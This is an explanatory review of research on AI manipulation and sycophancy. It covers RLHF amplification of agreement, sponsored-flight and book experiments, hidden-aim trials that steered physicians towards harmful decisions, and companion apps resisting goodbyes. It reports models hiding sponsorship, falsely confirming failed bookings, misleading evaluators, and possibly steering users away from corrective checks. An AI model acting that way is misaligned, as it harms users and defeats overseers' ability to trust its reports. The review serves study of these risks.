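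Other evidence also suggests that there is no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. The Polish result is a reason to test unaided performance regularly, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI erodes doctors' skills.

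### How the field results compare with the experiments

Field studies have not found error rates as high as those in the experiments where most people followed wrong advice, partly because they rarely measure the same thing. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues counted errors on images with a wrong suggestion, whereas the Swedish trial counted cancers across all women. Radiologists could follow nearly all of a good system's rare mistakes with little effect on the trial's cancer count, so the trial does not contradict the experiment.

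The Allegheny study comes closest to an experiment with planted errors, but its results are milder. Its workers could compare the score with the call and the records, while the radiologists in the experiment had only an image that they found hard to read. The German alerts appeared after the radiologist had formed an opinion. In both settings, professionals could check the advice against other information or their own opinion, which probably explains their resistance better than the fact that the work was real.

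The published field studies may also overstate how well staff catch technical faults. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that faults like Allegheny County's are common, but that few organisations disclose them. Researchers are unlikely to get data from an agency that hides its faults or never looks for them, and its staff may also be less able to catch them.

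## How an AI system can come to manipulate the person it assists

In the experiments and field studies so far, nobody stood to gain from the user's mistake, but Practice Fusion's opioid alert served a drug company. An operator can likewise instruct an AI assistant to serve a sponsor. An assistant can also start to steer people without such an instruction if its training rewarded answers that happened to steer them.

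### What counts as manipulation

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a flight, and two equivalent flights cost $300 and $550. The assistant recommends the $550 flight and doesn't mention the cheaper one. Whether this is manipulation depends on why the assistant omitted it and on how manipulation is defined.

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The traveller's weakness is that she cannot see the full list of flights and assumes that the assistant searched it for her. The definition explains well why the omission is wrong, since she cannot resist or allow for an influence she does not know about. This definition remains popular. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective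 hidden from the user.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden. House buyers may know that an estate agent baked cookies to make a home smell inviting, and still be drawn to it. People who struggle to cancel a subscription usually know that the company made it difficult on purpose. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that this view makes teaching victims to spot manipulation the obvious remedy, when it might be better to restrain the manipulator.

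He proposes a criterion of indifference instead. An influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and its method is not chosen in order to show people good reasons. The manipulator may use true or false statements, whichever work.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on a definition. They describe four conditions that existing definitions draw on:

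- incentive: influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training
- intent: the system acts as if it were planning how the influence will serve an objective
- covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences
- harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

Each condition has problems. A system can have an incentive and not act on it. Whether the assistant harmed the traveller depends on what it is compared with. If she would have found only a $600 flight by herself, the assistant saved her $50 compared with having no assistant, but cost her $250 compared with an honest one. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, but they find it hard to say how much a person must be unaware of, since few people understand how any AI system works.

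Applied to the missing flight, the three approaches give different answers:

| Why the $300 flight is missing | Covert exploitation | The four conditions | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search fault dropped it | No | Harm only | No |
| An airline secretly paid the operator, which told the assistant to favour it | Yes | Covertness and harm; the operator supplies the motive | Yes |
| Training rewarded booking revenue, and nobody asked for the omission | Doubtful, because nobody intended it | Incentive, covertness and harm; intent disputed | Yes |
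| A notice says that the assistant shows only airlines that pay | No | Harm, but little covertness | Possibly |

### Whether a model can intend anything

The hardest case is when nobody asked for the omission. Most people assume that AI systems have no intentions. If they are right, a definition of manipulation that requires intent can apply only to the developer or operator, and if neither meant to mislead anyone, there was no manipulation under that definition.

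One reply, from Carroll and colleagues, is to define intent by behaviour, so that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They stress that this does not imply that the system has a mind, and does not excuse its designers. One test they discuss is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. For example, a researcher could change the flight assistant's training so that omissions no longer raised revenue, and see whether it began to mention the cheaper flight. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, and several proposed tests require knowing what effects the system predicts, which is hard to extract from a language model.

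Another reply, suggested in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), is to attribute intent to the system based on the designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. This works well when an airline has paid the operator, but less well when nobody expected the behaviour, unless foreseeable effects are enough by themselves.

The most convincing reply does not rely on intentions. A behaviour can exist because of its effect on people even though nobody planned it. Klenk gives the example of software that tests versions of a web page on visitors and automatically adopts the most successful one. If the winning version contains a misleading button, the button is there because it worked on visitors, even though the owner never asked for it and the software had no plan to deceive.

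Training can select a language model's behaviour in the same way. Checking for selection also answers Carroll and colleagues' worry that a definition of manipulation without intent would cover accidents. A model that omits a cheap flight once, through random variation, has made an error. If it does so regularly because omissions earned more reward, the omission was selected for its effect. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), by Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, similarly distinguishes incidental from systematic manipulation. Researchers can look for selection by comparing a model before and after training, without first deciding whether it has a mind.

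### Instructions from the operator

An AI assistant can come to manipulate its users in three main ways. Someone can instruct it to, training that rewards user approval or engagement can reinforce manipulation, or the model can pursue a goal of its own that manipulation helps to achieve.

The simplest way is through instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a task similar to the flight example. Each model acted as a booking assistant and had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Its hidden instructions suggested favouring the sponsoring airlines but did not require it.

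Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose details suggested they were well off and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. A rich traveller gains nothing by paying the extra cost, though they may mind it less.

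In further tests, some models left out prices that would have made the sponsored flight look bad. Many did not disclose that a recommendation was sponsored, including GPT-5.1 in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. A model can therefore recommend the expensive flight fairly infrequently and still rarely disclose the sponsorship when it does. The models seldom lied about a flight's features.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found a similar pattern in how models described books. When models were instructed to persuade, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for non-sponsored ones, caveats and discouraging language were 55 points less common, and false claims were only 3 points more common. Models that had sponsored products to place but were not told to persuade described all the books in nearly the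 same way. Most of this steering works through emphasis and omission, so a fact-checker would miss it.

### Training that rewards approval

Training can produce the same behaviour without such an instruction if it rewards that behaviour. Developers commonly refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

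Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this can turn a slight human preference for agreement into a strong habit. A standard reward model assumes that

probability of preferring answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Training then shifts the language model towards high rewards. In the idealised case,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

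where β is the strength of the training.

Suppose users state a false belief and the original model agrees with them 20% of the time. People who compare the answers prefer the one that agrees in 60% of pairs. The odds are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and so do all correcting ones, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5:

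| Training strength (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The people who compared the answers had only a mild preference for agreement, but training compounded it and produced a model that agrees 94% of the time. The effect is small if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because there is little for training to amplify.

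Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition. Training increases agreement exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(β × reward) among the original model's answers. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase agreement, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

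It is less clear how strongly people prefer agreement in practice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the strongest preferences for agreement were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. Training on ordinary preference data therefore does not teach a model to flatter users in general, but it may teach flattery on particular topics or with particular kinds of user.

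This kind of sycophancy can leave the user's original plan unchanged. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' ratings could also lead a model to steer users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

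In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the risks. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

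The researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful answers. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of users were likely to approve when the assistant encouraged a destructive habit, and the conversations included hints about those users' personalities. The trained model encouraged the habit in those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

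Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then more often discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect.

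The study's main weakness is its simulated users, whose feedback the researchers designed to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues themselves call the set-up with the smoking example unrealistic. The experiments show what training will do if some users reward bad advice, but they don't measure how many real users would do so.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the output was correct. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each one and could consult the passage. The 10 who judged programs were students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each one and could run tests.

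Training raised the evaluators' approval but barely improved correctness. Evaluators also accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
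| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the result.

The experiment's design partly explains the programming result. The reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests, so nothing in the training favoured programs that also worked in difficult cases. But Wen and colleagues chose that reward because their evaluators checked programs in much the same way. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

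These evaluators made commission errors, much like the people in earlier experiments who accepted wrong advice. But in this case, training had shaped the wrong answers to get past the checks people make. Automation bias and manipulation overlap here because the more predictably people skip a check, the more training can reward errors that only that check would catch.

Later work has extended these results to other kinds of reward. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback made assistants more prone to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models, although El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful.

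The relative increases are large, but most of the underlying rates are low. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while the other model's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Increases in dishonesty also don't closely match gains in success. One model's sales pitches misrepresented the product more often after training (1.43% against 0.91%), yet its win rate against the untrained version rose by only 0.08 percentage points. Training for success can make a model less honest, but El and Zou do not show that the dishonesty causes the success.

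Companies use engagement in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chat model whose reward came mainly from a model of human preferences, with additional rewards from models built from real conversations to predict users' behaviour. Such a reward creates the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe, though it does not prove that the product manipulates anyone. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic ChatGPT update and blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

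### A model with a goal of its own

In the experiments on user feedback, models were rewarded for the steering itself. A model might also steer people because it serves another goal acquired in training. Carroll and colleagues point to the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and misleading them can help a program trained to win. An assistant with an unwanted goal could similarly steer its user away from a check that would lead to the assistant being corrected. Carroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems performed perfectly in training but pursued a different goal in new situations, so good behaviour in training does not rule out such a goal.

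Such a goal is difficult to distinguish from a habit that training rewarded. Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning sometimes described a plan to influence the user that the reply did not mention. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and rarely stated a harmful motive. But written reasoning does not necessarily reflect how a model arrives at its answer. The researchers think training may have distorted the reasoning so that it justified whatever had earned a reward.

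A method that detects deception in models deliberately trained to deceive may not detect deception that emerges from ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tested a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs on cue, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models, whose misleading answers had emerged from ordinary training. Passing a test for deception therefore rules out only the kinds of deception that the test can detect.

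### Why steering is worse than random error

An assistant that steers its user can do much more damage than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random. Suppose two assistants each give 100 pieces of advice, and 10 are wrong. The first makes its errors at random, and the user catches half of them. The remaining 5 do 1 unit of harm each, for a total of 5. The second makes all its errors where the user cannot check and where each mistake does 3 units of harm. The user catches none of them, and the total harm is 30.

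Both assistants are 90% accurate, but the one with steered errors does six times as much harm, because twice as many of its errors get through and each is three times as harmful. Two steered errors would do more harm than all ten random ones, since the user catches half of the random ones. If the user became more careful and caught 8 of the 10 random errors, the loss from them would fall from 5 to 2, while the loss from steered errors would stay at 30.

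The experiments provide some evidence that training can shift a system's errors toward ones that people miss. On the questions with the task-specific reward, Wen's evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. The false booking confirmations are closer to the invented case, because users could not see that the tool had failed.

An average can also hide who is harmed. If an assistant gave harmful advice in every conversation with 2% of its users and in none with the others, a test on typical users would find harmful advice in 2% of conversations. A developer might accept that rate if the mistakes were scattered across users, but here the same people would be harmed every time.

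The loss of 30 is a worst case, because users can sometimes get the missing evidence by asking for it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test of sponsored flights and tried four short requests that a user could add. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. The traveller in the example could have protected herself with such a request, but only if she had suspected that something was missing.

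## Controlled trials of assistants with a hidden aim

Researchers have tested whether an assistant can steer real people by instructing one to pursue a hidden aim and letting participants use it as an ordinary helper. They know which choices serve the aim, so they can count how often people make them. By contrast, the planted errors in the Pakistani trial of doctors using ChatGPT served no aim.

### Steering physicians towards harmful decisions

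Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care (intensive care for severe illness or injury of the brain and nervous system). The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI assistant.

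Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, without knowing it. The assistant guided the physician towards options that experts had agreed were correct under the aligned instructions, and towards options that experts had agreed were harmful under the adversarial ones.

Across 2,485 decision points, physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the aligned assistant and 49% of the time with the adversarial one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. The statistically adjusted increase in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Differences in skill between physicians cannot explain the increase, because every physician used both versions.

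With the adversarial assistant, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 with the aligned one. Of those 190, 141 reported nothing unusual about the adversarial assistant. Only two physicians in the trial suspected systematic steering, so nearly all of the other 49 noticed something odd without recognising it as steering. To protect themselves, physicians who think an assistant is merely unreliable might check a few of its answers, while those who suspect a hidden aim can check whether its errors all favour the same outcome.

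Clinical experience did not clearly protect Barrit's physicians, whereas senior doctors were harder to mislead in most of the experiments with ordinary wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care physicians were also much more resilient when an AI system made mistakes. Xu, one of the researchers, explained that experts can test an explanation against what they already know. An assistant with a harmful target might get around this by choosing explanations that fit an expert's knowledge, but that is only a guess. Another possible reason for the difference is that all of Barrit's physicians were working in their own field, so even the least experienced already knew a lot.

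Some physicians seem to have been harder to steer than others. Each faced about 11 decision points, five or six of them with the adversarial assistant if the two conditions were split equally. If every physician had an independent 49% chance of making a harmful decision at each of those points, only 2% to 3% would have made none. In fact, 35 physicians (16%) made none. They may have been more sceptical, or the harmful option may have been easier to spot in their cases.

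### A hidden aim with and without a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant needs skill in psychological manipulation to steer people, or only a goal. The study had 233 participants, recruited in Chinese and English.

Half of the participants faced financial choices about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others faced emotional problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but high recurring fees. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options were to withdraw from the problem, to vent without trying to solve it,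 and to blame oneself.

Participants rated all four options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One assistant had instructions to give unbiased help. Another had the hidden aim of moving the person towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

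Sabour and colleagues treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice. They counted a harmful shift when someone moved from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. The last column of the table adds together the people who moved to the good option and those who kept it:

| Scenarios and assistant | Harmful shift | Shift to the good option | Good option at the end |
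|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 48% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 15% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 16% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 66% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 37% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 40% |

The paper's abstract gives different rates of harmful shift for the financial scenarios than the table does, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the hidden-aim assistant. The table's figures come from the detailed results and, unlike the abstract's, add up to 100% with the other outcomes. The effect is large either way, at 33 percentage points in the detailed results and 26.5 in the abstract.

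The list of tactics made no detectable difference to the choices, but with only 38 people in each of these financial groups, the trial could have missed a difference of about ten points. Both manipulative assistants had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the person's vulnerabilities, so the trial does not show that a hidden aim was enough by itself. It shows that a ready-made list added little to an assistant already instructed to look for weaknesses.

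Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then discussed the topic with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side.

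In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other, it had the same goal but instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. A control group read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way changed sides:

| Topic | One-sided cards | Hidden goal, told not to deceive | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
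|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the model clearly beat the cards, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The instruction to manipulate made people significantly more likely to change sides only on health. The control cards may have been unusually convincing on that topic, because Akbulut and colleagues presented them as reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

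Akbulut and colleagues also used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses by the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses by the model told not to deceive. Despite this difference, almost the same number of people changed their minds with each model.

Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it made such appeals, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on outside sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when a person was already resisting. *Measuring Models Manipulation*, an article about a proposed test called Puppet, argues that software that looks for manipulative language can flag messages that change nobody's mind, and the correlations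 still support that criticism.

### Whether people notice, and whether it matters

Participants in these trials seldom recognised that the assistant had an aim. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about it directly, but some people mentioned signs of influence in their comments. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of people mentioned them when the assistant had only a hidden aim, and 28.9% when it also had tactics. In the emotional scenarios, 8.1% and 9.8% did. Most people still called the manipulative assistants helpful. In Akbulut's policy and finance studies, people tended to agree that the model had given them a balanced perspective, although it had argued for one side throughout.

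It is natural to suppose that steering works because people do not notice it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* offers a partial test. In this experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. Some people used a search page with sponsored books at the top, and others used an assistant based on one of five leading models:

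| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Noticed and correctly identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

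The last column is an average score for accuracy, and people who noticed no bias scored zero.

The neutral assistant works as a control because it had the same interface as the persuasive one and also put sponsored books first. People picked sponsored books about as often with it as with the search page, so chatting with an assistant was not enough to move them towards those books. The instruction to persuade raised the share who picked one by 34 percentage points.

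Telling people about the sponsorship did little to reduce this effect. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, although the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is also imperfect because the people who saw labels took part about two weeks after those who did not. If manipulation must be covert, the steering stopped being manipulation once it was disclosed, even though most of its effect remained. Klenk's definition fits this result better because it does not require secrecy.

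Having to avoid notice reduced the assistant's lead over the neutral one from 34 points to 14, apparently because it tailored its pitch less to the individual, voiced fewer reservations about the other books and described them more fully. A company that wanted to keep more of its customers unaware that they were being steered would therefore have to accept steering fewer of them.

Harm from the steering is hard to show in this experiment. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. People could give up their book for $1, and those the assistant had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. As a ProMarket article on AI shopping advice in general points out, the concern is more about bias that consumers cannot easily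 detect than about wrong advice.

### Open argument and slanted drafts

The large political persuasion trials of 2025 are a useful comparison because the models mostly argued openly for a candidate or a policy, and people could usually tell which side the model was on. Akbulut and colleagues summarise two of these projects. Lin and colleagues found that models persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues tested nearly 77,000 people and found that models were most persuasive when their answers contained many factual claims, and that tailoring the message to the person added little.

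Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In Lin's trials, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A person can in principle inspect a stated fact, which separates persuasion from manipulation, but few people will check twenty facts in one conversation. Someone who accepts a false claim is relying on wrong information, much as a doctor does who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid.

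A writing assistant can influence people without giving any advice. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts, and their opinions in a survey afterwards, leaned towards that side. They may have come to believe what they had written. Automation bias does not describe this effect well, since nobody asked the assistant for an answer and the question had no correct one.

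### Separating manipulation from automation bias

The 47-point increase in harmful decisions among Barrit's physicians combines at least three effects. The physicians lost the help of a good assistant, they received wrong advice, and the assistant used the conversation to push that advice. Only the last effect is specific to manipulation. Sabour's trial has the same problem, because its neutral assistant had no hidden aim but also gave people useful help.

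Ordinary reliance on wrong advice could account for much of the harm done by an adversarial assistant. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors may have lowered the rate of correct leading diagnoses by around 41 points among physicians who saw a flawed recommendation, after adjusting for the sound cases and for physicians who never consulted ChatGPT. The rate of correct decisions among Barrit's physicians was 58 points lower with the adversarial assistant. On this rough comparison, errors without an aim do more than half as much damage as deliberate steering, but the two trials used different cases, doctors and models.

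A better test would add two groups to a trial like Barrit's. One would work without an assistant. The other would use an assistant that recommends the same harmful options by mistake, with no aim of promoting them. Researchers could create this assistant by giving an otherwise helpful model false reference information. It would still answer questions and discuss objections as a helpful assistant normally does.

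Suppose that the physicians made harmful decisions 15% of the time when working alone and 35% of the time with the mistaken assistant. The 47 points would then divide as follows:

| Comparison | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of good advice | 15% − 2% | 13 points |
| Ordinary reliance on wrong advice | 35% − 15% | 20 points |
| Steering | 49% − 35% | 14 points |

The 15% and 35% figures are invented, and the real values could be very different. If the mistaken assistant did as much harm as the adversarial one, the hidden aim would have added no harm, and the remedies for automation bias might be enough. If the mistaken assistant did little harm, teaching doctors to watch for ordinary errors would probably leave most of the danger in place.

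The mistaken assistant would have to be wrong as often as the adversarial one, and at the same decision points, and should sound equally confident at the start. Their responses should then differ when, for example, a physician mentions a test result that contradicts the recommendation. A mistaken assistant might change its recommendation, while one with a hidden aim would try to explain the result away. Researchers could therefore learn from the conversations by counting how often each assistant conceded a point, left out a relevant fact or discouraged a check.

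Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, came close to this design with a simpler task. They asked 589 people to judge whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI system. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. They also misled people more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did, so the deceptive argument had an effect beyond ordinary reliance on the system. But the explanations were fixed texts, so the experiment did not test what an assistant gains by adapting to a person's replies.

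The other trials separate different parts of the problem:

| Trial | Comparison group | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|
| Barrit and colleagues | Same model, steering towards correct options | Lost good advice, wrong advice and steering |
| Sabour and colleagues | Neutral assistant | Lost good advice, wrong advice and steering |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Assistant with neutral descriptions | Having a recommendation at all, and steering |
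| Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided cards | Conversation with a model, and its hidden goal |
| Danry and colleagues | Wrong verdict without an explanation | The deceptive explanation |

The book experiment had no comparison group whose assistant enthusiastically recommended whatever it thought the person would like best. If people took such honest recommendations about 60% of the time, the 61.2% would reflect ordinary trust in a recommendation, which the sponsor had merely redirected. An earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), has a similar limit. It varied which of two books a shopping assistant promoted, which separates the assistant's influence from the appeal of the books but not the effect of dishonest promotion from that of honest advice.

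Recording people's own answers first helps identify whose answers the assistant changed, but it could also alter the result. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Sabour and Akbulut both asked participants for an initial rating, so their trials may understate how far an assistant can move someone who has not yet formed a view.

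### From planted aims to everyday use

These trials all measure what happens once an assistant has an aim, not how often assistants in use have one. Akbulut's team also measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users about policy. The tactics appeared in 64.5% of responses when the model was instructed to use them, 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal, and 1.9% in a control condition. A hidden goal alone apparently made the model much more likely to use them.

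The participants also had less to lose than they would in real life. Barrit's physicians were not treating patients, and Sabour's participants played someone in an invented situation. Real consequences might make people more careful. On the other hand, an assistant that someone has used happily for months might steer them more easily than one they first used in a one-hour study.

People in these trials could not easily leave the conversation early. Sabour's trial required at least ten turns and Akbulut's at least five. Outside a study, someone who found an assistant pushy or repetitive could close it and ask another.

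Changes of opinion may also overstate changes in behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues let participants spend part of their bonus payment on the side they ended up supporting. In the policy studies, 49% of people changed sides after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 31% after reading the cards. The share who donated to a campaign differed less, at 14.7% and 12.1%, and that difference could be due to chance. The effect on money was clearer in the finance studies, where 62% invested part of a bonus after talking to that model and 52% did so after reading the cards.

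## Signs of manipulation in products people use

In the trials, researchers gave an assistant an aim and measured its effect. The aim of a commercial chatbot is uncertain. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but usually only the company knows the instructions and training behind it. A harmful answer may be an error or come from a tendency to agree with the user. Evidence of steering has to connect the answer to an aim that the user did not share.

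### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

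The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The model had been trained partly to win user approval, which OpenAI then used as part of the evidence that it was ready, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well.

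OpenAI's account is good evidence that training had reinforced flattery, but weaker evidence of manipulation. Nothing in it suggests that the update pushed people towards a particular belief or purchase. The update might still count as manipulation under Klenk's criterion of indifference, because training favoured answers that pleased people whether or not they gave good reasons. The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and outsiders cannot inspect the reward signals. OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers' doubts is easier to believe, since it makes the company look worse. OpenAI gives no figures on how many people acted on the model's advice.

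### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, romantic partner or confidant, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether users say goodbye at all. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

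They then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
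| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps were real, not the users. Its headline average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app that lowers the average to 31% when included.

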